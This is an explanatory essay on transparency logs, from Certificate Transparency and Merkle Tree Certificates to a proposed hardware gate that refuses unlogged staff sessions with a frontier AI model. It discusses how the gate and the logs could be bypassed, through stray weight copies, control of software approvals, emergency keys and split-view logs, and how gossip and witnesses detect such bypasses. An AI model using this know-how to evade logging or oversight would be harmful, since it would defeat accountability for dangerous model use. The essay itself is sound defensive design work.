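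For years after 2018, authorities could still issue unlogged certificates to customers who asked for them. Some DigiCert customers accepted browser warnings in order to keep a domain name secret, perhaps because it would reveal a new brand or the layout of an internal network. DigiCert ended this option on 1 June 2026, two weeks before a new obligation took effect.

Chrome's root programme decides which certificate authorities Chrome trusts. Its policy, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), requires authorities from 15 June 2026 to log every precertificate in at least one log that Chrome accepts before issuing the corresponding certificate. DigiCert's *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs* says the requirement also covers final certificates, but the policy only recommends logging those, within 24 hours of issuance.

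Google can now influence logging in two ways. Chrome refuses certificates without enough timestamps, and the root programme can punish authorities that fail to log. An authority that logs a precertificate in a single log but issues the certificate without timestamps satisfies the root programme, but Chrome will reject the certificate. An authority that signs a precertificate, never logs it and issues the certificate anyway has broken the programme's rule, even if nobody ever opens the site in Chrome.

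Refusal works even if nobody discovers the violation, so it also works against intruders like the one at DigiNotar, who would have ignored any policy. The rule for authorities covers certificates that no browser has seen, but Google can act on a breach only after someone finds it. Google may then restrict the authority's certificates or remove the authority from Chrome.

The root programme also requires authorities to report their own failures in public. In 2026 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, filed an incident report in Mozilla's public bug tracker because its policy document lacked a statement that it followed the root programmes' rules. Its staff had known about the requirement, which also took effect on 15 June, but missed the deadline. Let's Encrypt reported the failure even though it put no user at risk, which shows how closely authorities follow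 the browser makers' demands when their place on the trusted list depends on it.

### Certificates that cannot exist outside a log

Each timestamp is a signature, and signatures are about to become much larger. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge the signatures websites use today, so browser makers and certificate authorities are preparing replacements. ML-DSA-44, one of the smaller options, uses 2,420 bytes for a signature and 1,312 for a public key, instead of 64 for each. A typical secure connection carries five signatures, two of them timestamps, and two public keys. Simply replacing them all would increase their total size from 448 bytes to about 14,700. Let's Encrypt cites Cloudflare research in which a meaningful share of connections failed at roughly that size.

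The draft specification *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem by reversing the order of issuance. Today an authority signs a certificate or precertificate and then sends it to someone else's log. Under the draft, each authority keeps a log of everything it issues. It adds an entry for the site and then signs the tree, which certifies every entry in it. Other parties, called cosigners, check that the log has only grown and add their own signatures. Some cosigners also act as mirrors, keeping a public copy of the log.

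The finished certificate contains the site's details, an inclusion proof and the signatures on the part of the tree that the proof leads to. The browser checks the proof, so it no longer relies on a promise of later inclusion. An authority cannot make such a certificate without putting the entry in a tree, because the certificate includes hashes from the tree.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) calls it impossible to issue a Merkle tree certificate "without including it in a public tree". The hashes alone guarantee only that the certificate is in a tree, since an authority could sign a tree and show it to nobody. Mirrors are responsible for making the tree public. DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, says Chrome plans to require two signatures on these certificates, one from the authority and one from a mirror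 run by a different organisation. An authority and a mirror could still conspire to hide a certificate, but this is about as hard as hiding one now, when an authority that runs its own log needs a false promise from only one other operator. Apple has chosen a stricter rule of three cosignatures, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*.

A smaller version of the certificate has no signatures on the tree. The authority periodically designates the current size of its log as a landmark. The browser's maker checks the corresponding hashes and sends them to browsers in the background. When a user visits a site, the server sends only the site's details and an inclusion proof that leads to a hash the browser already has. Browsers with outdated landmarks receive the larger version.

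Google and Cloudflare have been testing this smaller version on real traffic. Cloudflare was not a trusted authority, so for each experimental certificate it also published an ordinary one from an authority that Chrome trusts. According to slides on transparency.dev, Google's servers fetch the landmarks and check that they are consistent. The servers also confirm that each new certificate matches an ordinary one that Chrome would accept, so a mistake by Cloudflare should not expose users to a false certificate.

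Valenta, in *MTC experiment early results*, reported on a trial with 1,000 domains and half the users of recent Chrome Beta versions:

| Measurement | Merkle Tree Certificates | Ordinary certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Median connection time | 105 ms | 116 ms |
| 90th-percentile connection time | 348 ms | 380 ms |

The largest proof took 512 bytes, or 16 hashes, and Valenta expects 700 to 800 bytes if the whole web adopts the system. Most browsers received new landmarks within 23 hours. The ordinary certificates in the comparison used today's small signatures, so the difference should widen once signatures grow. These results show that the design is fast and works on real networks. The experiment did not test its protection against hidden certificates, because there were no independent mirrors or cosigners.

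Google plans to start production use in the first quarter of 2027 with organisations that already run established certificate logs, and to admit other authorities in the third quarter. It has also opened a separate trust store for testing. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) says test certificates will go through the same two-signature check as production ones. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* reported that tests between different organisations' systems were under way and that most other major browsers had announced support.

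Certificate authorities are also preparing. Cloudflare has applied to become one and plans to issue the new certificates in the first quarter of 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Let's Encrypt aims to have a test system in late 2026 and a production system in 2027.

To keep logs small, the draft lets authorities delete entries for certificates that expired long ago. Clements says Chrome will check that test logs keep entries for at least 14 days after expiry. Chrome's new certificates will last at most 47 days, so few people will need the old entries. Deletion would suit access records badly, because they stay relevant for much longer than certificates.

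### Three conditions for refusal

Refusing unlogged certificates works on the web because a forger has to show a certificate to benefit from it, and the browser checks it at that moment. But a company can run a private certificate authority for its own machines, and Chrome does not require that authority to log anything. DigiCert now recommends a private authority to customers who used to opt out of logging. Using an AI model resembles the private case because it does not require an outsider's acceptance.

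The party that checks certificates must also be separate from the party that issues them. The browser runs on the visitor's device under rules its maker chose, so the authority cannot switch the check off. If DigiNotar's own servers had made the check, the intruder could have disabled it. The separation is imperfect because Google makes Chrome and also runs an authority and several logs. The need for separation is also why Chrome will require an outside mirror for Merkle Tree Certificates, where the authority operates the log itself.

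Finally, a few browser makers can impose a rule on everyone. Website owners cannot choose their visitors' browsers, so they need certificates that work in all the major ones, and an authority that cannot supply them loses its customers. For example, in a change unrelated to logging, Chrome plans to reject certificates from authorities that use a common type of key, P-256, from 15 March 2027. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) reports that about one in four unexpired certificates on the web were issued under such authorities. Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, and the authorities must issue the replacements under other keys. Google announced the date in a blog post and did not need a law or the authorities' consent.

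That power does not extend to software whose makers neglect the check. Some apps outside the browser test certificates against a frozen copy of Chrome's list of logs. Google warns that these apps get no protection, because the frozen list includes two imitation logs whose signing keys are public. Anyone can use those keys to produce valid timestamps for a certificate that no real log has received.

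## Who could refuse model use that was not logged

Unlike a certificate, output from an AI model can usually be used without anyone else accepting it. An attack method from a model without safeguards works equally well whether or not the developer logged the session, and the victim cannot check how the attacker learned it. People who want to stay out of an access log therefore lose nothing by doing so, unless someone else can refuse unlogged model use as browsers refuse unlogged certificates.

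### Output that has to pass a check

A software company could set its deployment system to reject any AI-written change that arrives without a receipt from the access log. But code has no reliable mark of its origin, so an engineer could paste in the output of an unlogged session and present it as handwritten. To prevent that, the company would have to require a record for every change, including those that people typed themselves. Browsers can require timestamps for every public certificate because each one comes from an authority that can obtain them. No comparable authority exists for code that people type, and an engineer could always retype model output from a second screen. The check would also cover only the code that the company deploys, not attack code, which runs on victims' machines without their consent.

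A check works better where the output has official force. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps the model and scoring rubric secret so that applicants cannot tailor proposals to them, but an applicant who appeals needs evidence that the agency used the declared model on the unaltered proposal.

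Bicakci's design runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor and its memory that even the machine's owner normally cannot read or change. In a step called remote attestation, the processor signs a hash of the software loaded there, using a key that the chip maker certifies. Each score comes with a signed bundle that links the hash of the original proposal, the hash of the cleaned-up text that the model received, the measurement of the model and rubric, the time and the output. An appeals board could throw out any score without a valid bundle. Bicakci adds that the bundle does not show that the score was fair.

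A grant score resembles a certificate in that it has no effect until an institution accepts it. Even here, a member of the human review panel could consult an unlogged model at home and present its opinion as their own. For the uses that matter most, such as finding a security flaw or planning a seizure of power, there is no appeals board. Refusal has to come before the model answers, from someone who controls a thing that the user needs:

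| Party | What it could check | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own device | Whether the server's software is in a public log | The user's data |
| The serving hardware | Proof that the log contains this session | The weights, or a key to the session |
| The cloud host or chip maker | Whether the machine runs software that logs | Computing power |
| Buyers, insurers and investors | An auditor's findings about the log | Contracts, cover and money |
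| Regulators and courts | Reports that the law requires | Permission to release a model |

### Phones that refuse unlogged software

Apple and Meta already run AI services in which a phone refuses to use a server whose software is missing from a log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system that handles requests too demanding for the phone itself. It works as follows:

1. Apple publishes a measurement of all the code on its servers in an append-only log. It promises to publish the software itself within 90 days, so that researchers can inspect it.
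2. A security chip in each server lets only code signed by Apple run, and the server can attest to what it is running.
3. When a user makes a request, a load balancer that does not know who the user is offers the phone a small set of servers.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurement with the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.

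A server running unlogged software receives nothing it can decrypt. The check guarantees only that the software is logged. A harmful release could still handle requests for up to three months before outsiders received a copy to examine.

Meta built a similar system for summarising WhatsApp messages and suggesting replies. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes how the phone checks the server. The phone sends the server a random number that must appear in the attestation, so that nobody can replay an old attestation. The attestation also contains a hash of the server's key, which ties the encrypted connection to that machine. The phone then checks that the signatures lead back to the chip maker AMD, whose root key is built into the app, and that Cloudflare has signed a record of each software component. Finally, it checks a list of withdrawn components,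 which Meta republishes every three hours.

Cloudflare, an outside company, operates Meta's log. Meta describes it as a simple log, and it is not a Merkle tree, so it lacks the compact proofs that an auditor could use to catch a rewritten entry. Meta also keeps its models and system prompts private. The log contains their hashes, which show that a model has changed but not how.

The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed Meta's source code and found no way around the limits on how the service may use messages. It cautioned that the guarantees depend mainly on AMD's and NVIDIA's protective hardware, which is fairly new and has an imperfect record. In its view, full verifiability would require Meta to open all the source code and have attestation cover all of it. Even then, *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation identifies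 the software without ruling out flaws or backdoors in it. Google took a less demanding approach for the first release of its own service, Private AI Compute, relying on an external auditor's approval of the design and leaving deeper independent checks for later.

Apple or Meta could bypass the check by changing the phone's software, because each company writes the code for both the phone and the server. Researchers might notice such a change, since the altered software would be on millions of phones.

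These systems protect users from the operator because users can withhold their data, but they do not protect the public from an insider. An employee who wants attack code from a model chooses the software on both the requesting device and the server, and can send the request to any machine that holds the weights. The logs also list software releases, not sessions. Apple designed its system to delete a user's data after each response and to keep its own staff from seeing it, so it would hide an insider's session as thoroughly as a customer's.

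Meta already uses hardware that refuses to load an unlogged model. Before a protected server loads a model, it verifies that the log's operator has signed the model's hash. An access log could use a similar check, although Meta's requires a log record once per version of the model, not once per use.

### A device that decrypts only what is in the log

Anyone who holds an encrypted file and its key can decrypt the file without leaving a trace. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) starts from this problem. As a teenager, Ryan left his parents a sealed envelope that said where he was going for the evening. They could open it if he failed to come home, but otherwise he would find it still sealed. He wanted the same arrangement for encrypted data so that, for example, the public could know how often government agencies read private communications.

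His answer is to lock the key inside a small hardware device. The device also stores H, the root hash of the log as it last saw it. An official who wants to decrypt something has to follow these steps:

1. Read H from the device.
2. Enter the decryption request in the log.
3. Obtain the log's new root hash, H′, with an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof from H to H′.
4. Give the request, H′ and both proofs to the device.

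The device checks the proofs, decrypts the data and replaces H with H′.

The operator could still cheat by keeping a separate branch of the log for the device alone. Ryan therefore has the device also sign its current H together with a value that users supply and nobody could have predicted, such as a combination of random numbers from several of them. Users can then check that this H belongs to the log they have been reading. If the official denies them access to the device or the log, Ryan advises them to assume that the agreement has broken down.

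### A log service that takes part in every login

*Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar result without special hardware. Its system, larch, records a user's website logins so that, if an attacker gets hold of the user's laptop, the user can find out which accounts the attacker opened. Larch splits each login secret between the user's device and a log service, so neither can log in alone. The service does not learn which sites the user visits.

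The password version shows how a single message can be both the request for help and the log entry. The user's device holds a secret share s for each site and a secret key x. The log service holds a secret z. B is a public starting value, Z is B^z, and r is a random number that the device picks for this login:

```
device sends:       u = B^r
                    v = Hash(site) · B^(x·r)
service returns:    v^z = Hash(site)^z · B^(x·r·z)
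device computes:    password = s · v^z / Z^(x·r)
                             = s · Hash(site)^z
```

The pair u and v encrypts the site's identifier, and only the holder of x can decrypt it. The service stores the pair as the log entry and uses v to calculate its answer. To stop a hijacked device from sending an invalid pair, larch also requires a zero-knowledge proof that the pair encrypts one of the user's registered sites, without revealing which.

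When larch handles a password login, the device ends up with the complete password. An attacker who controls the device can keep the password and log in again without the larch service, so larch guarantees a record of only the first login to each site. Larch avoids this with FIDO2, the standard behind hardware security keys and passkeys, because every login needs a new signature that the device and the service produce together. An attacker who has entered an account may still be able to add their own credential and bypass larch from then on.

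Larch adds little delay. With a four-core client and an eight-core server, Dauterman and colleagues measured 150 milliseconds for a FIDO2 login and 74 milliseconds for a password login. They estimated the computing and data costs of ten million FIDO2 logins at between $19 and $38. An AI developer with a thousand privileged sessions a day would take 27 years to reach ten million.

Like larch's passwords, decrypted model weights can be reused without asking again, so a log that recorded only their release might miss every later session. Recording each session requires keeping the weights inside protected hardware and sending the user only the answers.

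### The same method applied to a model

Ryan's device could be adapted to guard a model. Suppose the developer encrypts the weights of the version of model A that has no safeguards, and the only key is in a chip, called the gate, inside the serving machine. At 21:40 on 14 September, the log contains entries 0 to 2 from the earlier example, and the gate has stored their root.

1. Staff member 0417 asks for a session. The gate issues a random number.
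2. The access system writes entry 3, with the time, the person, the model, the reason and the gate's random number, and sends it to the log.
3. The log operator adds the entry and returns a signed tree head for four entries, the inclusion proof c and g, and the consistency proof c, d and g.
4. The gate checks the operator's signature and computes two roots:

```
d        = SHA-256(0x00 || entry 3)
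h        = SHA-256(0x01 || c || d)
new root = SHA-256(0x01 || g || h)

old root = SHA-256(0x01 || g || c)
```

5. If the new root matches the tree head and the old root matches the stored one, the gate decrypts the weights in protected memory, opens one session and stores the new root. Otherwise the weights stay encrypted.
6. When the session ends, the gate hashes the conversation and submits the hash as a closing entry. It opens no further session for staff member 0417 until it has proof that the log contains that entry.

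The random number is an addition to Ryan's design. His device can safely accept the same proofs twice because decrypting the same file again reveals nothing new. With a model, a second session could cover a different subject, so each entry must open only one session. The closing entry is also an addition, needed because the sample entry at the start included a hash of the conversation, which does not exist yet when the gate has to allow or refuse the session. If someone cut a session short, the log would still contain an opening entry without a matching closing entry.

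Decrypting a large model for every session would be slow. The machine could instead keep the weights in protected memory and have the gate release a key that works for one session.

The design works only if several of its parts are trustworthy:

- **The chip.** The developer has the machine in its own building, which is the best position from which to attack it. AMD excludes some attacks from what its protection covers, including ones that infer secrets from a program's use of shared hardware. Meta also notes that NVIDIA's Hopper chips leave their main memory and the links between chips unencrypted. Ryan suggests that an international group of companies with reputations to protect could manufacture the device jointly.
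- **The software around the model.** A program that handles decrypted weights could copy them out, and a flawed one could accept prompts without a session key. Outsiders would need to inspect this software and confirm by attestation that the machine runs it.
- **The absence of other copies.** Training produces the weights before any gate can encrypt them, and developers keep backups and intermediate versions. One unencrypted copy on an ordinary server makes the gate irrelevant.
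- **The log's availability.** If the log is down, nobody can open the model, and the developer will want an emergency key. Larch allows users to register a backup security key for the same reason, but whoever steals that key can log in without a record.

Dauterman and colleagues propose a partial remedy for the last problem, which is to divide the secret among n log services so that any t of them can approve a login. An audit then needs n − t + 1 services, so that it includes at least one that took part in any given login. With three services and a threshold of two, one can fail without blocking either model use or the audit. The missing copies have no such remedy, because no one can prove that a file does not exist somewhere else.

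Anyone who can approve new software for the gate can bypass it, and so can anyone with an unencrypted copy of the weights. If the developer's management controls both the approvals and the unencrypted weights, the gate restrains junior staff but not the chief executive. Most of the parts exist separately, but nobody appears to have combined them to control staff access to a frontier model. Ryan published a design, larch is a working prototype of about 5,700 lines of code, and Meta's log check on models runs in a commercial service.

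### The cloud host and the chip maker

A frontier model needs specialised chips, which an insider who controls the weights may not control. The owner of the data centre could therefore refuse to run any machine that does not attest to having a gate, and would not need to read any prompts to do so.

The closest existing arrangement is Apple's use of Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that some Apple AI features would run on Google Cloud with NVIDIA chips. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two Google engineers, describe a joint serving platform built with help from Intel and NVIDIA. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For parts that could leak user data if tampered with, the attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors, so that a single dishonest or careless supplier cannot defeat it. InfoQ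 (2026) reports that DigiCert also provides attestation as a neutral party for Google's confidential machines. The Apple service was still a preview in the summer of 2026.

In that arrangement the tenant checks the host. Apple alone approves the software, and its devices reject servers that run anything else. To enforce a rule against unlogged use, the host would have to check the tenant, and Google would refuse machines whose tenant had not installed a gate. The attestation technology could serve either purpose, but the host would need a reason to impose such a rule on a large customer.

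A developer that owns its data centres has no outside host. Google, for example, runs its Gemini models on chips of its own design. If only some hosts imposed the rule, an insider with a copy of the weights could rent machines from one that did not.

The chip maker has wider reach because many companies' data centres use its products. NVIDIA's protected chips already start only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. But firmware cannot distinguish logged sessions from unlogged ones, so NVIDIA would have to require a gate as part of the approved system. The host or the chip maker could drop that requirement at any time, and a government with authority over the company might order an exception. Neither Apple's arrangement nor Meta's includes such a rule.

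### Buyers, insurers and investors

Companies and governments that do business with an AI developer could make payment conditional on a complete access log. A ministry might write this condition into a contract. An insurer might refuse to cover damage from unlogged sessions, which would give the developer's management a financial reason to install a gate that blocks them.

None of them can check from outside whether the log is complete, so they would depend on auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that users, investors and insurers lack reliable ways to verify what developers claim about safety. It proposes independent audits that cover the whole organisation, including internal use of models, with secure access to confidential information. It defines four levels of assurance, from the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what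 the company provides, to audits that can rule out significant deception by the company.

An auditor of an access log needs something close to that highest level, because the auditor's main task is to find out whether the company is hiding a copy of the model. Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. They also note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. External auditing will nonetheless become more common soon. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

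Even a well-informed buyer can decline only the next contract, and by then the unlogged session has happened and the insider has the answer. The buyer may also be responsible for the unlogged use. If an official uses a model without a record to gain power over rival agencies, that official's ministry is unlikely to cancel the contract over it.

### What the law requires

Of the laws considered here, California's is the most specific about internal use, but it does not require a log. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from using its models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary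 of any assessment of that internal risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

A developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Unauthorised access to the weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If staff member 0388's copying of model A to another server turned out to be theft, that provision would not require the developer to report it unless it led to someone being injured or killed.

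The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators reduced the figure from $10 million. For any company large enough to be covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

If a developer promised in its published framework to log every privileged session, the promise would be enforceable, because the law makes a developer that breaks its own framework liable for the penalty. The developer could later withdraw the promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The law is harder to apply to government use, because the California Legislature excluded lawful federal activity from the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

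The European Union's AI Act contains a logging duty, but for a different purpose. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, products such as software that screens job applicants will have to record events automatically, and their providers will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. A researcher's session with an unreleased general-purpose model does not count as a high-risk system, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Act's fines are larger than California's, and for providers of general-purpose models they can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

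The US Congress has many AI proposals but has passed no comprehensive statute. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. An earlier House bill would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state laws.

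By December, three stronger bills were under discussion: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues say that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, since it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

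A regulator could refuse to license a model's release, but that would not stop an employee from using the model before it is released. The regulator could still make a gate a condition of approval, and inspect the gate before the developer brought a new model into use.

### Refusal and punishment

Only the gate refuses unlogged sessions. A cloud host or chip maker could make that refusal harder to avoid by denying computing power to machines without a gate. The phones in Apple's and Meta's systems refuse unlogged software rather than unlogged sessions, and they do so to protect their users' data.

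Buyers, insurers and authorities mostly punish unlogged use after it happens, and they would first have to learn of it from a leak, traces in other systems or an employee who speaks up. California's AI law protects such employees from retaliation, but only if their job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an unlogged session would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

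These outside parties are more useful before any unlogged use happens. They can insist that the developer install a gate, that someone else control its software, and that auditors search for stray copies of the weights.

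## Catching a log that shows different people different records

A gate that requires proof of logging gives little protection if the log's operator keeps one tree for the gate and another for everyone else. The gate checks its tree, finds the session and allows access to the model, but a regulator who reads the other tree finds no record of that session. Engineers call this a split view. Certificate logs are vulnerable to the same attack, since an operator could show a forged certificate to the victims' browsers and leave it out of the list that monitors read.

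### One log, two tree heads

Take the seven-entry log of 14 September, in which entry 1 records that staff member 0388 copied the weights of model A to another server. A regulator may inspect the developer's machines, where the copying left traces, so the operator shows the regulator the true list. The public gets a version in which entry 1 is an ordinary session. The operator starts this second version at 11:30, as soon as entry 1 arrives, and adds every later entry to both. A prime marks the hashes that differ:

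| | Shown to the regulator | Shown to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | Weights of model A copied | Unreleased model A |
| Hashes on the path to the root | b, g, k | b′, g′, k′ |
| Signed tree head | 7 entries, root R | 7 entries, root R′ |
| Inclusion proof for entry 3 | c, g, l | c, g′, l |
| Consistency proof from three entries | c, d, g, l | c, d, g′, l |

Every proof in each column succeeds against that column's tree head, so neither audience has reason to suspect anything. But comparing the two tree heads proves misconduct, because a list of seven entries has only one root and the operator has signed two. Anyone with the operator's public key can confirm this without seeing the entries.

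The evidence is weaker if the tree heads differ in size. A journalist who saved the public tree head at 17:00 has one for three entries, and the regulator has one for seven. Logs grow, so the difference in size alone does not show a contradiction. The journalist has to ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two, which the operator cannot produce. But Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, point out that a failed request leaves nothing to show a third party. Operators do not sign consistency proofs, so nobody can establish where a bad one came from, and a server that does not answer may be down. They propose that everyone who hears of the failure repeat the request independently. The operator of an access log could reduce the problem by signing a tree head at the same time every day, so that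 any two readers would have tree heads from the same time to compare.

Once an operator has split a log, it must keep each group of readers on its own branch indefinitely to avoid detection, because each reader accepts only tree heads that extend the last one they accepted. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), a draft standard for logs of the encryption keys used in messaging apps, describes three ways to detect a split. Readers can compare tree heads with each other, request a tree head anonymously, or rely on a third party that signs only one branch.

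### Gossip

Engineers call the first method gossip. In the simpler of two protocols by Chuat and colleagues, a browser attaches its latest tree head to the requests it already sends to websites, and each web server replies with the largest tree head it has seen. If the sizes match, both sides compare roots. Otherwise, both ask the log for a consistency proof and keep only the larger tree head. They can safely discard the smaller one because the proof has shown that the larger tree contains it, so anything that contradicts the smaller tree would also contradict the larger.

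In the second protocol, each message contains two tree heads and the consistency proof between them, which usually saves the recipient a query to the log. Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with one browser in a thousand taking part. Gossip caused extra log queries equal to 8.6 per cent of those browsers' secure connections under the first protocol and 0.006 per cent under the second. About 70 per cent of the participating browsers held a tree head from the previous 24 hours, and the share fell only to 64 per cent when google.com was the only participating website. These shares measure how well tree heads spread, which is only indirect evidence that the protocol would catch an attack.

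Gossip works only if everyone who compares tree heads is connected, directly or through others. Otherwise the operator can show each isolated group its own branch. A government that controls a country's network might try to isolate its users, but Chuat and colleagues think a single traveller could expose the attempt by taking a laptop abroad and connecting to a participating server there.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, also worked on gossip. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2015) proposed three mechanisms. A browser could return a certificate's timestamps to the website they came from, which would pass them on to auditors. The browser could also leave tree heads with websites for later visitors to pick up, or report directly to an auditor that the user trusts.

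Browsers adopted neither design. Both required website owners to install new software, and owners often update their servers by hand. Privacy was the more difficult problem. A tree head is the same for everyone and reveals little, but a timestamp belongs to one certificate and therefore identifies a site that the user has visited. *AD Review*, a review of the draft on the task force's mailing list, found that returning the timestamp can harm privacy even if it goes only to that site, which already knows about the visit. If someone visits the site from one place, then opens the browser somewhere else, and the browser returns the timestamp without the user going back to the site, the site can link the two locations. The last version of the draft, by Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), expired in July 2018.

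Browsers could not simply ask the logs for proofs either. *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) explains that querying the logs for every connection would compromise privacy and overload the logs. A browser would also have to save each timestamp until the entry appeared, and an attacker could flood it with valid certificates until it discarded the forged one before checking it. At that time, Chrome did no auditing and instead required one timestamp from a log run by Google.

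Gossip has worked better in messaging, where one company controls the software at both ends. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes how the Messages app includes hashes from Apple's key log in the encrypted part of a small percentage of messages. The recipient's device then compares these hashes with what Apple has shown it. Users don't have to do anything, and Apple's servers cannot read the hashes in transit.

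The readers of an access log could compare tree heads by much simpler means. If a regulator, an auditor, two newspapers and a university each received a tree head at midnight, they could email the roots to each other. They would have to do so across institutional and national lines. If an American agency and a European one compared roots only with their own contractors, the log's operator could show each group a different record without being detected.

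McMillion's second method, the anonymous query, needs no cooperation between readers. A regulator fetches the tree head twice, once under its own name and once through an anonymous channel. An operator that cannot tell who is asking will probably send the wrong branch eventually. This works even for a confidential log, because only the tree head has to be available anonymously, while the entries can stay behind a login.

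### Chrome's spot checks

Chrome now checks a small random sample of timestamps against Google's own copy of the logs. This catches a log that has promised to include a certificate and never published it. Users who chose a setting called Enhanced Safe Browsing were the first to send samples, and DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, proposed extending the checks to everyone who had not switched Safe Browsing off. For most users the check now works roughly like this:

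1. Chrome selects a connection at random and picks one timestamp from the certificate.
2. It looks for the timestamp on a list of up to 1,024 common ones that Google has already delivered to the browser. If the timestamp is there, the check ends.
3. Otherwise Chrome computes the hash of the corresponding log entry and sends Google only the beginning of it. Google replies with the endings of all the logged hashes that begin the same way.
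4. If the right ending is missing, Chrome reports the timestamp to Google.

Google learns that the user visited one of several sites, but not which one. A browser can never send more than three full reports.

Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, asked the browser's engineers how often this happens, because the documentation and the source code disagreed. Chris Thompson of Chrome confirmed the figure in the code, one connection in 10,000. If p is the chance that Chrome selects a given connection and n is the number of connections that use an unlogged certificate, the chance of at least one check is:

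```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The term in brackets is the chance that one connection escapes, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all of them do. With p at 1/10,000, the results are:

| Uses of the unlogged certificate | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

Mass interception would therefore be hard to hide. The forged Google certificate from DigiNotar produced queries from 298,140 internet addresses. If each address had made one connection, using a version of Chrome that does these checks, about 30 connections would have been selected for checking. The chance that none would be selected is less than one in a trillion. In practice, detection would be less likely than this. The formula assumes that Chrome makes a fresh random choice each time, but Lehmkuhl found that it remembers its choice for a given certificate until the user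 restarts the browser, so repeat visits add little. An attacker who controls the victims' network could also try to block the queries to Google.

The checks are nearly useless against an attack on a single victim. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the system "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" and that it is useful for catching logs that misbehave by accident. According to Thompson, the most recent log it caught was Sabre 2025h1, which had missed its deadline for adding entries. Catching targeted attacks would require a sampling rate several orders of magnitude higher. Lehmkuhl noticed that because most people visit popular sites most of the time, someone who sees a query can usually narrow it down to about two likely sites. DeBlasio accepted that this privacy problem rules out a higher rate under the present design.

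Misuse of a privileged model usually resembles an attack on a single victim more than mass interception, since an insider may need an unrestricted model for only one evening. If auditors sampled receipts from an access log at Chrome's rate, they would have a 0.5 per cent chance of catching any of fifty hidden sessions. At a thousand sessions a day, however, an auditor can check every receipt, and doing so exposes nobody's browsing history. Checking every receipt still doesn't solve the original problem, because the log operator may be showing auditors a different tree from the one it shows everyone else.

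### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that countersigns a tree head after checking that it extends the last one the witness saw. The countersignature is called a cosignature, and readers of the log refuse tree heads that lack enough of them. For the log of 14 September, the process works as follows:

1. The witness has stored the tree head for three entries, whose root combines g and c.
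2. At midnight, the operator sends the signed tree head for seven entries, with root R, and the consistency proof c, d, g and l.
3. The witness checks the operator's signature and uses the proof to recompute both roots.
4. If both match, it signs the new tree head together with the current time, and replaces the old one in its storage.
5. The operator attaches the cosignature to the tree head and sends both to anyone who uses the log.

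If the operator later asks the same witness to sign the public version, with seven entries and root R′, the witness refuses because it already has a different root, R, for that size. It now holds the pair of signatures that proves the fraud. Waiting for an eighth entry does not help the operator, because no consistency proof leads from R to the other branch.

The witness needs to store only the latest tree head of each log, however large the log becomes. With a witness, readers also don't need to find one another, because two readers who trust the same witness have in effect already compared tree heads.

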